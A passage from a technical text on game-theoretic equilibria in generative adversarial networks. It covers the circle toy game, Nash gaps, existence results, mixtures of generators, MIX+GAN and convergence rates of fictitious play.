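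More recent experiments show that a generator can collapse even when training is stable. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, trained small networks on a dataset of 1,000 equally common digit combinations. They used two penalties on the discriminator, one for steep changes in its score around real samples and one for steep changes around generated samples. With both penalties, training was stable under the classic GAN loss and the pairing loss, but the generator produced only 693 of the combinations with the classic loss, compared with all 1,000 with the pairing loss. With only the penalty on real samples, training diverged under both losses.

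Sun and colleagues also treat cycling and traps as separate problems, since a generator can cycle around a good solution as well as a bad one. To test this, they averaged the generator's weights over training, which is known to reduce the effects of cycling. Averaging improved the results with both losses, and the pairing loss kept about the same advantage.

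## When a GAN game has no pure equilibrium

The one-point game has no pure equilibrium. Theorem C.1 doesn't prove this, because it only rules out convergence of best responses, and they can also fail to converge in the three-point circle game, which has a pure equilibrium.

### The one-point game

Suppose some pair (θ, φ) were a pure equilibrium. The generator's only best response to a bump at φ is θ = φ, so the generated point would sit at the centre of the bump and score 1. The average real score is at most about 1/3, so V would be at most about −2/3. But for any θ, the discriminator can raise V to about 1/3 by moving its bump to the data point furthest from θ. That is a gain of about 1, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

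The same calculation gives the value of V for each order of play. If the generator moves first, the discriminator's best reply makes V about 1/3 for any θ, so min max is about 1/3. If the discriminator moves first, the generator puts its point under the bump, which makes V the average real score minus 1. The discriminator's best choice is then to put its bump on a data point, so max min is about −2/3. The two values differ by 1, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁹.

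Limiting each player's choices to the three data points loses very little and turns the game into a small table of payoffs.

| | φ = 0 | φ = 2π/3 | φ = 4π/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ = 2π/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| θ = 4π/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −2/3 |

The generator picks the row and the discriminator picks the column. At a pure equilibrium, V would have to be the largest entry in its row and the smallest in its column. The largest entry in every row is 1/3 and the smallest in every column is −2/3, so no entry is both. The game is matching pennies with three faces instead of two, and it does have a mixed equilibrium with value 0. Arora and colleagues make a similar comparison with rock, paper, scissors, and refer to their appendix for GANs that lack a pure equilibrium. Their first example lacks one, but their second does not.

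The game doesn't have a good approximate equilibrium either. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, measure the distance from equilibrium by the Nash gap, which adds up what each player could gain by changing alone:

max over φ′ of V(θ, φ′) − min over θ′ of V(θ′, φ)

The first term of the Nash gap is never below min max and the second is never above max min, so the gap in the circle game is at least 1 for every pair of angles. One of the players can therefore always gain at least 1/2. The pair closest to an equilibrium has the bump on a data point and the generated point 0.26 radians to one side, where the score is 1/2. V is then −1/6, and each player could gain 1/2.

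Researchers have used the Nash gap, also called the duality gap, to monitor GAN training. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) notes that the gap is zero at a pure equilibrium. In the circle game, it is 1 whenever the bump is on a data point, wherever the generator is. Someone monitoring the gap would therefore see its lowest possible value throughout the cycle and could not tell from it that the generator was jumping 120° every round.

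The size of the gap depends on the data. If the most common data point has probability p₁ and the next most common p₂, the generator does best to commit to the first point, so min max is p₂. The discriminator also does best to commit to that point, so max min is p₁ − 1, and the gap is 1 − p₁ + p₂. For the earlier probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the gap is 0.95. For 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it is only 0.03. The game still has no pure equilibrium, but the players have much less to gain by moving.

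### Which player's limits are responsible

Arora and colleagues mention only the generator's limited capacity in their comment on the first example. But setting each player's number of points to one or three independently shows that the discriminator's limits matter more.

| Generator's points | Discriminator's bumps | min max | max min | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
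| 3 | 1 | 0 | −2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator with three points can match the data, which makes V zero for every discriminator and lowers the min-max value from 1/3 to 0. That value can't go lower because, for any generator, V averages to zero over all positions of the discriminator's bump, so at least one position makes V zero or more.

A discriminator with three bumps can put one on each data point, as in the equilibrium of the three-point game. The generator then can't push V below 0, so max min rises from −2/3 to 0. Max min can't go higher, because the generator can always place its output on the data point the discriminator scores highest.

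In the third row, the game is realisable, meaning the generator can match the data, but it has no pure equilibrium. When the discriminator's scoring function is a single bump, the generator does better by moving all three points under it, and the discriminator then moves the bump away. A realisable game has a pure equilibrium only if the discriminator has a scoring function that gives the generator no reason to stop matching the data.

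In the standard existence result for realisable games, the equilibrium discriminator is constant. Any constant works for a Wasserstein GAN, and in the original GAN the constant is 1/2. Farnia and Ozdaglar also prove the result for f-GANs, which replace the Jensen–Shannon divergence with another divergence built from a convex function f. For these, the constant is the slope of f at 1.

Farnia and Ozdaglar doubt that this equilibrium is useful in practice. Training uses a finite set of samples, so a generator that reproduces their distribution exactly has only memorised them. Leading GANs also restrict the generator, for example with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. These restrictions stop the generator from reproducing the training samples, so the existence result no longer applies.

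### Generators that can collapse to any point

The converse of the existence result also holds for a large class of games, those in which the discriminator can score everything 1/2 and the generator can put practically all of its output at any chosen point. A fully connected generator can do this by ignoring its random input. Arora and colleagues assume the same ability in their existence theorems.

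If the discriminator commits first and the highest score it gives anywhere is s, the generator can put all its output where the score is s. Real samples score at most s, so with measuring function f, the payoff is then at most f(s) + f(1 − s). This is at most 2f(1/2) because f is concave. A constant score of 1/2 achieves that value, so max min is 2f(1/2).

If the generator commits first, the best it can do is 2f(1/2) + d, where d is the smallest distance from the data that any available generator achieves, as measured by the available discriminators. This distance is zero only if some generator is indistinguishable from the data to every available discriminator. For the original GAN with an unrestricted discriminator, d is twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The gap between min max and max min is therefore d, and the game has no pure equilibrium unless d is zero.

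When d is small, the game still has a good approximate equilibrium. If the best generator plays against the constant discriminator, the discriminator can gain only d by changing its strategy, and the generator can gain nothing. So exact equilibria can disappear when the best generator falls slightly short of matching the data, even though neither player can gain much by deviating from this pair.

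### Gaussian data that are too wide for the generator

Farnia and Ozdaglar's Theorem 1 gives explicit examples among well-known GANs. The data are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator multiplies standard Gaussian noise z by a matrix W and adds a shift u, so its output is Wz + u. The matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, which means that it can't stretch the noise in any direction. The generator can centre its output correctly, but its samples are always too tightly bunched. The theorem says that there is no pure equilibrium in any of three cases:

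- f-GANs with an unrestricted discriminator, if the noise and data have the same dimension and t²f″(t) never decreases as t grows. The original GAN meets this condition.
- The second-order Wasserstein GAN, which measures distance by squared displacement.
- The ordinary Wasserstein GAN in one dimension, where the discriminator can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1 in size.

In the one-dimensional Wasserstein case, let σ = 2 and let the generator output wz + u with |w| ≤ 1. Its closest match to the data is w = 1 and u = 0. The data density is then higher than the generator's where |x| exceeds about 1.36, and lower where |x| is smaller. The discriminator's best response is D(x) = |x|, up to an added constant, because it rises as steeply as allowed towards both tails. V is then 0.80, the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

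But with this discriminator fixed, the generator gains by moving away from zero in either direction, because the discriminator scores samples higher the further they are from zero. The table gives V for several shifts, with w = 1. The last column is for narrower data, discussed in the next part.

| Shift u | V for σ = 2, discriminator = distance from 0 | V for σ = 1/2, discriminator = minus distance from 0 |
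|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 3 | −1.40 | 2.60 |
| 10 | −8.40 | 9.60 |

For σ = 2, V falls without limit as u grows, so the generator has no best response and the procedure can't finish its first round. If we restrict u to between −10 and 10, the generator jumps to one end. The discriminator's best response is then highest at the other end and decreases all the way toward the generator's position, so the generator jumps to that other end. It keeps jumping between the two ends and never returns to the middle, where the data are.

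The general argument about collapse gives the same answer, because the generator can set w close to zero and put its output anywhere. Max min is 0 and min max is 0.80. The argument works for the Wasserstein GAN in any number of dimensions, but it only shows that one of the players can gain from some change in strategy, perhaps a large one. Farnia and Ozdaglar's proof shows that an arbitrarily small shift is enough, which matters more for gradient training.

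The proof uses the fact that, for any permitted w and u, the best discriminator in the one-dimensional Wasserstein game is convex (its graph bends upwards). With that discriminator fixed, V as a function of u therefore bends downwards. Such a curve can have a peak but no valley, so the generator can always lower V by shifting u slightly in one direction or the other.

In the original GAN, the ratio of the data's density to the generator's grows towards the tails because the data are more spread out. This makes log(1 − D(x)), the quantity the generator minimises, concave in x. Its average over the generated samples is then concave in u, so again it has no local minimum. For the second-order Wasserstein GAN with a quadratic discriminator, Farnia and Ozdaglar rule out even local equilibria, where neither player gains by a small change.

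### Gaussian data that are too narrow

Limited capacity doesn't always remove the equilibrium. In Remark 1, Farnia and Ozdaglar reverse both inequalities, so that σ is below 1 and W must stretch the noise by a factor of at least 1 in every direction. The generator's samples are then always too spread out. They show that the closest generator is part of a pure equilibrium in both the second-order and the one-dimensional Wasserstein games.

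When σ = 1/2, the closest generator again has w = 1 and u = 0, but now the real samples are more concentrated near zero than the generated ones. The best discriminator is −|x|, which scores samples higher the closer they are to zero. Putting every sample at zero would be the generator's best response, but it can't shrink its output, so the best it can do is keep w = 1 and u = 0. Any shift raises V (last column of the table). The pair is therefore an equilibrium, even though the generated samples are twice as spread out as the data.

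The general argument doesn't apply here because this generator can't collapse. The generator in Theorem 1 is too narrow but can still become narrower, while the one in Remark 1 is already as narrow as it can be.

The players may still fail to reach this equilibrium through best responses. Suppose the generator starts with w = 1 and a shift of u. The discriminator's best response has a single peak at −uσ/(1 − σ), and the generator's best response is to move its centre there. Each round therefore multiplies the shift by −σ/(1 − σ).

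For σ = 1/4, the factor is −1/3, so a shift of 1 becomes −1/3, then 1/9, and the players converge. For σ = 1/2, the factor is −1, and the generator alternates between 1 and −1 forever. For σ = 0.9, the factor is −9, and the shifts grow without limit even though the generator's spread is nearly right. When the two spreads are almost equal, the discriminator can detect little except the shift, so it places its peak far out on the opposite side.

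### Freezing the discriminator of a trained GAN

To test whether real GANs reach an equilibrium, Farnia and Ozdaglar trained three standard kinds. Two were Wasserstein GANs. One limited the discriminator's slope by clipping its weights, and the other by penalising steep gradients. The third was an original GAN with spectral normalisation. They trained each one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) for 200,000 generator iterations, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000.

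At a pure equilibrium, the generator cannot lower the objective any further. In all six experiments, the objective fell rapidly from the start and the pictures lost their quality completely. The trained pairs were therefore not even local equilibria, since ordinary gradient steps were enough to lower the objective.

The rapid fall in the objective is better evidence than the loss of quality that these GANs were some way from equilibrium. A generator can collapse against a frozen discriminator even when the pair is very close to equilibrium. In the earlier game with outcomes A and B, suppose the generator matches the data and the discriminator scores A at 0.5 and B at 0.501. The generator does best by producing only B, which ruins its samples but lowers V by just 0.0005. We would therefore expect worse pictures under a frozen discriminator when the payoff is linear in the generator's distribution.

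The experiment tests only the pairs that training reached, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium elsewhere in these games. Farnia and Ozdaglar found that their estimates of the generator's divergence from the data never reached zero. They attribute this to the restrictions on the generator and conclude that the realisable equilibrium was unavailable. But Remark 1 shows that an unrealisable game can still have an equilibrium. Most of the trained pairs passed a gentler version of the test, in which the discriminator could readjust slightly as the generator moved.

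Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, similarly concluded that a GAN doesn't need to reach an equilibrium to produce good samples. They examined the shape of the loss around trained GANs and found that training had converged to a stable point that was a saddle of the generator's loss. The generator could still have lowered its loss by moving in some directions with the discriminator held fixed, yet its samples were excellent.

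Some recent work still uses the ideal equilibrium as its target. *UCD* (2025), a paper on GANs that generate images of a requested class, periodically uses the discriminator in a classification task during training and treats higher accuracy as a sign that the GAN is closer to equilibrium. Higher accuracy may well indicate a more useful discriminator, but it doesn't measure what either player could gain by changing alone. Freezing one player and training the other tests that directly.

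### How finite samples can remove an equilibrium

So far the players have known the data distribution exactly. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists finite samples and finite models as reasons the ideal equilibrium analysis fails. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) shows how it can fail even when the true generator is available.

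Zhang's data are short sequences of correlated Gaussian numbers, arranged in a ring, with the same statistics at every position. The generator produces such sequences by filtering random noise, and the filters it can choose from include the one that produced the data. The discriminator computes averages of squared quantities, such as the variance of a weighted sum of the numbers. The payoff is the squared difference between these averages for n real and n generated samples. Whether an equilibrium exists depends on which averages the discriminator can choose.

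In the first version, the discriminator chooses one weighted sum and compares its variance in the two sets of samples. Because the sets are random and independent, their covariances almost never agree exactly, even with the true filter, so the discriminator can find a sum whose variance differs. But once that sum is fixed, the generator can adjust its filter to match the variance and bring the payoff to zero. The discriminator then picks another sum, so there is no pure equilibrium.

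Using sequences of four numbers, Zhang started the generator at the true filter and then optimised it against the discriminator's best response. The error in the generator's covariance began at 0, on a scale where the true covariance has size 1, and rose to an average of 2.1 with 10 samples, 0.18 with 1,000 and 0.018 with 100,000. Zhang suggests that the errors become so small partly because gradient descent stops at a solution near its starting point. Many worse filters would probably match the chosen variance just as well.

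In the second version, the discriminator compares several sums at once. The game then has a point where the payoff and both players' gradients are zero, so gradient training could stop there. This point isn't an equilibrium, because the discriminator could still gain by moving, but it gets closer to being one as n grows.

In the third version, the discriminator's averages ignore position in the sequence and depend only on the strength of each frequency. The generator can match the sampled strengths exactly, which makes the payoff zero for every discriminator. Any generator that does this forms an equilibrium with any discriminator, and the generator's error shrinks as n grows.

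The game with the third discriminator has an equilibrium because that discriminator ignores accidental differences that the generator cannot reproduce. The circle game needed a discriminator with more capacity to have a pure equilibrium, whereas this game needs one that ignores part of the data. In both games, whether a pure equilibrium exists depends on how well the discriminator's choices fit the generator's.

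### Existence results for larger networks

GANs with large networks are more likely to have an approximate equilibrium. *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that a GAN's payoff, though complicated as a function of the networks' parameters, is convex in the generator's distribution and concave in the discriminator's scores. Sion's minimax theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium for such payoffs if each player's set of choices is also convex and compact. Networks of a fixed size don't meet the convexity condition, because the average of two available choices isn't always available.

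A larger network can represent the missing averages, because it can contain several smaller networks side by side and average their outputs. In the circle game, for example, the average of three one-bump discriminators is a discriminator with three bumps, and an equal mixture of three one-point generators is a generator with three points. Replacing both players with these larger versions closes the gap completely, as the table of capacities shows.

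Gidel and colleagues use this idea to prove that a single pair of networks can form an approximate equilibrium when their opponents are smaller. Their theorem covers Wasserstein GANs whose generator takes one random number as input. If each network has p parameters, neither can lose more than about ε to an opponent whose size is of order ε√p, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With 100 million parameters and ε = 0.01, the opponent would have about 100 parameters, if we also ignore the theorem's constant factor. The theorem therefore offers little guarantee against opponents of equal size. Arora and colleagues had earlier proved that an approximate pure equilibrium exists when the discriminator has p parameters and a specially designed generator has roughly p²/ε² parameters, up to logarithmic factors.

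Two papers from 2025 obtain equilibria by restricting the game. One of them, *Dictionary-Transform Generative Adversarial Networks*, replaces the networks with linear maps and states that the resulting game has an equilibrium. Its proof needs both players' sets of choices to be convex. It calls the discriminator's set "effectively convex" on the grounds that a penalty term enforces the constraint. But a penalty discourages some choices without making the set convex, so this step needs a better argument.

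Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that games between neural networks may have no equilibrium, and look for conditions that guarantee one. They assume the payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. They also assume two-layer networks whose width grows roughly as the cube of the number of training samples. Under these assumptions, alternating gradient steps from a suitable random start reach an ε-approximate equilibrium with high probability, for any ε > 0.

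The paper mentions GANs as a motivation, but a standard GAN doesn't satisfy these conditions. The theorem applies when both networks are evaluated on fixed sets of inputs, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output as its input. The payoff is also linear in the generator's distribution, so it lacks the curvature the theorem requires.

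## Randomising over generators and responding to history

The one-point circle game has no equilibrium in fixed angles, but it has one in which both players choose at random. Suppose the generator picks one of the three data points with equal probability for each sample. Its samples then have exactly the data distribution, even though each fixed generator makes only one point. Real and generated samples have the same average score wherever the bump is, so V is 0 for every φ and the discriminator can't gain by moving it.

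The discriminator has to randomise too, because the generator would move under any fixed bump. If the discriminator also puts its bump on each data point with probability 1/3, a generated point on any data point is under the bump a third of the time. Its expected score is then 1/3, the same as the average real score, and would be lower anywhere else on the circle. So the generator can't push V below 0 either. The two strategies form a mixed equilibrium with value 0, between the 1/3 and −2/3 that the two orders of play give without randomising.

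The two players don't always use the same probabilities at equilibrium. If the data points have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the generator copies those probabilities, but the discriminator still picks each point a third of the time. The generator has to match the data because the discriminator would otherwise move to an under-produced point. The generator's payoff depends only on where the bump is, so the discriminator has to pick every point equally often to keep any one from being a better choice for the generator. With these data, best responses permanently abandoned the rarest point, whereas the equilibrium generator produces it with probability 0.25.

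### How many generators a mixture needs

Arora and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that a finite mixture of generators is enough for an approximate equilibrium in a much wider class of GANs. They assume that the measuring function is bounded, that payoffs and scores change gradually with the networks' parameters and inputs, and that for any chosen point, some generator can put nearly all of its output there. If the discriminator has p parameters, a uniform mixture of about p/ε² generators, up to logarithmic factors, forms an ε-approximate equilibrium with the discriminator that scores everything 1/2.

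The proof starts with the value of the game when players may randomise. As before, the discriminator can guarantee itself 2f(1/2) by scoring everything 1/2. The generator can hold it to nearly the same value by drawing a real sample x and using a generator that outputs almost exactly x. This produces nearly the data distribution, and the discriminator can't exploit the small difference because its scores change only gradually.

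That mixture may contain infinitely many generators, so the next step is to draw T of them at random. Against any one discriminator, the average payoff over these T generators is probably close to the average over the whole mixture. The probability that the two averages differ by more than ε/2 shrinks exponentially in ε²T.

The sample has to work against infinitely many discriminators at once. It is enough to check a finite set of them, called a net, that contains a close neighbour of every discriminator, because neighbours have nearly equal payoffs. The logarithm of the net's size grows roughly in proportion to p. With T around p/ε², the chance of failure against each discriminator in the net is therefore small enough that, with high probability, the sample works against all of them.

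Three generators are enough for the circle because the data have only three points. The general bound is far larger. For a discriminator with a million parameters and ε = 0.1, it is about 100 million generators, ignoring the constant and the logarithm.

The generators in such an equilibrium can also produce little variety. If the T generators come from the mixture in the first step, each one reproduces a single real sample, so together they memorise only about p/ε² samples.

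### Folding the mixture into one network

Theorem 4.3 combines the mixture into a single larger generator, which gives an approximate pure equilibrium. This generator runs its random input through all T original generators and uses one extra random number to select an output. A small two-layer network divides the range of the extra number into T equally likely intervals. For every original generator except the selected one, it adds a large negative number just before the final activation, which sets that generator's output to zero. The larger generator then sums the outputs, of which normally only one is non-zero.

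For the circle, the network could output the first data point when its standard Gaussian input is below −0.43, the second when it is between −0.43 and 0.43, and the third when it is above 0.43. A network of this kind can't jump from one choice to the next, so it may mix two outputs near the boundaries. Steeper transitions make these mixtures as rare as we like.

The folded generator contains about p/ε² networks of p parameters each, or roughly p²/ε² parameters in total. Arora and colleagues leave open whether pure equilibria exist for the convolutional networks used in practice, because those networks don't include the selector.

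The limited-capacity theorem of Gidel and colleagues implies almost the same trade-off between the sizes of the two players. A network needs about q²/ε² parameters to match an opponent with q parameters, which is also the number that folding requires.

Arora and colleagues' theorem allows any bounded concave measuring function, but it requires a specially built generator that can fool the discriminator. Gidel and colleagues' theorem applies to ordinary fully connected networks and doesn't require the generator to match the data, but the payoff must be linear in both the generated distribution and the discriminator's scores.

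Gidel and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a pair, using the game Colonel Blotto instead of a GAN. Two players divide equal armies among three battlefields, and the larger force wins each battlefield. A predictable division is easy to beat, so a good player has to randomise. The researchers trained one network for each player by gradient steps, with random numbers as input. Across 40 runs, a best response could win less against the trained network as training went on, and the network learned to avoid both splitting its army evenly and putting it all on one battlefield.

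But folding doesn't stop best responses from cycling. They cycle in the second circle example, where the generator is already an equal mixture of three one-point generators.

### MIX+GAN

Arora and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method, MIX+GAN. It trains up to five generators and five discriminators together, as many as fit in a graphics processor's memory. Each network is weighted by the probability of using it, and the payoff is the weighted average over all generator-discriminator pairs. Gradient steps adjust both the networks and these probabilities.

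They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured the results by the Inception Score. This score is high when a trained image classifier assigns each image to a class with high confidence and the images cover many classes. The baseline, DCGAN, is a GAN built from convolutional networks.

| Method | Inception Score |
|---|---|
| DCGAN | 7.16 |
| DCGAN, five times larger | 7.34 |
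| MIX+DCGAN, five generators and five discriminators | 7.72 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 3.82 |
| MIX+Wasserstein GAN | 4.04 |
| Real images | 11.24 |

The larger DCGAN is a control, because a mixture of five has about five times as many parameters as a single pair. Arora and colleagues tuned the larger network over 27 combinations of settings, and it still gained only 0.18, compared with 0.56 for the mixture. So the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the mixture's improvement. But when they mixed the parts of a stacked GAN, which generates images in several stages, the scores got worse.

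The experiment doesn't show that the baseline did worse because it lacked an equilibrium. Five generators are far fewer than the number in the theorem, and Arora and colleagues didn't measure how much either player could still gain by changing alone. Five separate generators can also produce more varied images because each specialises in different ones, whether or not the players are near an equilibrium. A more direct test would be to freeze one side of each trained GAN, as Farnia and Ozdaglar did, and compare how much the other side gains with and without the mixture.

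The incentive to collapse seems to have remained. Arora and colleagues found that some networks' weights shrank during training, and they preserved variety by adding a penalty that keeps the weights close to equal. We would expect the generators' weights to shrink because, when everything else is fixed, the payoff is linear in these weights, so the generator does best by putting all the weight on its single best network.

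### Fictitious play on the circle

In fictitious play, the players instead find the right probabilities by responding to history. Each turn, a player makes a best response to the average of all the opponent's past choices, as if the opponent were picking one of them at random. Brown proposed the procedure around 1950 as a way to solve games.

The players choose only among the three data points, A, B and C. The discriminator gains most by putting its bump on the point the generator has visited least. The generator does best at the point where the bump has been most often. As before, the discriminator moves first in each round, and each player breaks ties alphabetically.

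The generator starts at A. B and C tie for the fewest visits, so the bump goes to B and the generator follows. The next two bumps go to C, which the generator hasn't visited. After the first, the bump has been at B and C equally often, so the generator stays at B. It moves to C after the second. Two bumps at A then bring it back to A. Its first six choices are therefore A, B, B, C, C, A, with two visits to each point.

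If the generator responded only to the latest move, it would move to a new point every round. With fictitious play, it tends to stay at each point for longer as the game goes on, for 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6, 4, 8, 5 and then 10 turns. The table shows the record at the end of several of these stays, with the Nash gap for the players' averages in the last column.

| Generator's turns | Latest run | Visits to A, B, C | Largest share | Nash gap |
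|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 turns at A | 5, 2, 2 | 56% | 0.15 |
| 30 | 8 turns at B | 9, 13, 8 | 43% | 0.11 |
| 63 | 12 turns at C | 19, 19, 25 | 40% | 0.07 |
| 165 | 20 turns at B | 52, 62, 51 | 38% | 0.04 |

The average converges to the data distribution, but the generator never settles. By turn 10,000, each point's share is within about half a percentage point of a third, while the generator stays at one data point for about 80 or 160 turns at a time. The latest generator alone would make only one point, as with ordinary best responses. To match the data distribution, one would have to keep the past generators and draw from them at random. Averaging their angles wouldn't work, since the point halfway between two data points isn't in the data.

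The growing runs also explain how fast the average improves. The run lengths come in pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 4, 3 and 6), and the m-th pair takes 3m turns, so the first m pairs take about 1.5m² turns, while the imbalance in the visit counts grows only in proportion to m. Dividing the imbalance by the number of turns t gives a gap of about 0.54/√t. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes about 3,000 turns, and each further halving multiplies the total by four.

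### How fast the averages converge

Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in every finite zero-sum game. Danskin extended the result to games with a continuum of choices, provided the payoff is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. As Ge and colleagues state his theorem, the payoff from best-responding to the opponent's average approaches the value of the game from any starting choices. The original circle game, where both players may choose any angle, meets these conditions.

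A later version of Danskin's theorem allows slightly inaccurate best responses, which matters for neural networks because training rarely finds exact ones. *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Zero-Sum Games* proves the convergence result differently, by treating fictitious play as a step-by-step approximation of a continuous-time process.

None of this guarantees quick convergence. Robinson's argument implies that, when the players have m and n choices, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant. For the circle's 3×3 table this is t^(−1/4), much slower than the run above. If each player has 100 choices, under this bound the gap could take around 10³⁹⁶ turns to reach 0.01, ignoring the constant.

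In 1959 Karlin conjectured that the true rate is 1/√t in every game. Whether this holds for the circle game depends on how the players break ties. Apart from a sign and a constant, the circle game's payoff table is the identity matrix, with 1 where the two choices match and 0 elsewhere. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan showed that an adversary who decides every tie can slow convergence on the n×n identity matrix to t^(−1/n), which is t^(−1/3) with three data points.

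A fixed order of preference removes this problem. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that the gap then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t for any table with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It also proves that the gap shrinks no faster than this for the identity matrix if each player starts from a single choice. The players in the paper move simultaneously, whereas the discriminator moves first in the circle run, but the reasoning is similar. Each phase of play adds at most a constant to the accumulated gap, and the number of rounds in the phase is at least the size of that gap.

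*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proves the conjectured rate for generalised versions of rock, paper, scissors. The rate holds under any tie-breaking rule that both players share, provided they start the same way.

The conjecture is false in general, even when no ties occur after the first move. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed such a case, a game with ten choices per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the players move from one copy to the next. The copies cancel each other's progress, so each time the players return to a copy, it behaves as if it were starting again.

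The gap can shrink arbitrarily slowly. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) gives, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). Again, each best response after the first move is unique. The game for k = 4 has only 20 choices per player, and at its rate, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes on the order of 100 million turns, compared with 10,000 at Karlin's rate. It is still unknown which features of a game guarantee the faster rate, so we can infer little from the circle's rate about a game between large networks.

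Fictitious play is slow partly because players move in discrete turns. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) notes that the continuous-time version has a gap of order 1/t, as Harris showed in 1998. In continuous time, a player can switch as soon as another choice becomes better, so it doesn't overshoot by a whole turn.

The averages may also fail to settle on one equilibrium if the game has several. In the circle's table, each player has only one equilibrium mixture, so both averages converge to it. In the games that Moon studies, one player has a whole region of equilibrium mixtures. That player's average approaches the region but has too much momentum to stop inside it, and the opponent's occasional moves away from equilibrium prevent it from settling on the edge. A GAN whose discriminator can't distinguish between several generator mixtures might drift similarly.

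### Fictitious GAN

Ge and colleagues apply fictitious play to GANs in a method called Fictitious GAN. The discriminator trains against a uniform mixture of past generators, and the generator trains against all the past discriminators together. They prove that, if both players find exact best responses, the average of the generators' distributions converges to the data distribution and the discriminator's score converges to 1/2.

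The proof combines Danskin's theorem with the formula for the optimal discriminator. The discriminator's best response to a mixture of generators is the same as its best response to one generator with the average distribution. Its payoff is therefore −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the average and the data. By Danskin's theorem, this payoff approaches the value of the game, −log 4, so the divergence approaches zero. But the theorem requires a continuous payoff, and the logarithmic payoff can be minus infinity, so the proof would need an extra step to cover the original GAN.

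In this theorem, the current discriminator converges, but the current generator may not. With the logarithmic payoff, the discriminator has a single best response to any average that covers the data, and this response changes smoothly with the average. The generator's payoff is linear in its own distribution, so it can keep jumping between extremes.

The average can approach the data slowly. When their game of zeros and ones is started again at 10% ones, the next two generators produce only ones, which raises the average to 70%. The following 14 produce only zeros, and the average falls to 12% before the generator switches again. The swings then shrink, and the average approaches 25%.

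In practice, Ge and colleagues replace each best response with several gradient steps. In their experiments with images, they also keep only the five most recent past models because memory is limited. The convergence theorem assumes that the players remember everything, so it doesn't cover this version.

Forgetting does matter on the circle. If each player in the earlier run responds only to the mixture of the opponent's last five choices, the generator soon enters a permanent cycle of four turns at A, three at B and three at C. The mixture then cycles too, and in eight of every ten turns the generator's last five choices leave out one data point.

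Networks trained by gradient steps may behave better than this. On eight clusters arranged in a circle, the arrangement that had made the ordinary GAN of Metz and colleagues rotate, Fictitious GAN produced samples from all eight. The results on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret:

| Method | Baseline score | With past models |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, trained without class labels | 6.16 | 6.63 |
| DCGAN, trained with class labels | 7.16 | 7.27 |

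Ge and colleagues took both baseline scores from earlier work. Their own reproduction of DCGAN scored 6.72, higher than the 6.63 they report for the fictitious version. If that reproduction is the right comparison, the method gave no improvement without labels. With labels, the gain was 0.11, but each score has a margin of about 0.10. MIX+DCGAN raised the same labelled baseline by 0.56.

Scores generally rose as Ge and colleagues stored more past models, which is a better sign for the method, although with one of the two losses they tested, the score dipped slightly at four models. This suggests that memory helps, but it is unclear whether a much longer memory would continue to help.

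Responding to a long history takes a lot of storage and computation. In the circle game, the players only need to count visits to three points, but two trained networks are almost never identical, so each has to be stored separately. After t turns, each new update also has to use all t past opponents. Reducing the circle game's gap to 0.01 takes 3,000 turns. With networks, that many turns would mean storing 3,000 generators and 3,000 discriminators, and each player would evaluate past opponents about 4.5 million times even if it updated only once per turn. MIX+GAN avoids this growth by training a fixed number of networks, but it has to train them all at once.

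### Solving for the weights

Fictitious play gives every past choice the same weight, including the poor choices made early on. *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* uses a method called Parallel Nash Memory, which also stores past networks but calculates how often to use each one. It keeps a table of the payoffs between all stored generators and discriminators and uses linear programming to find a mixed equilibrium. Each player then looks for a best response to the opponent's equilibrium mixture. If these responses bring any gain, the method adds them to the table and solves it again.

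On the circle, this method quickly finds the exact equilibrium. Suppose both players start at A and break ties alphabetically. The discriminator adds B in the first round, the generator adds B in the second, the discriminator adds C in the third and the generator adds C in the fourth. The table is now complete, and its solution gives each data point probability 1/3. In the fifth round, neither player finds an improvement, so the method stops.

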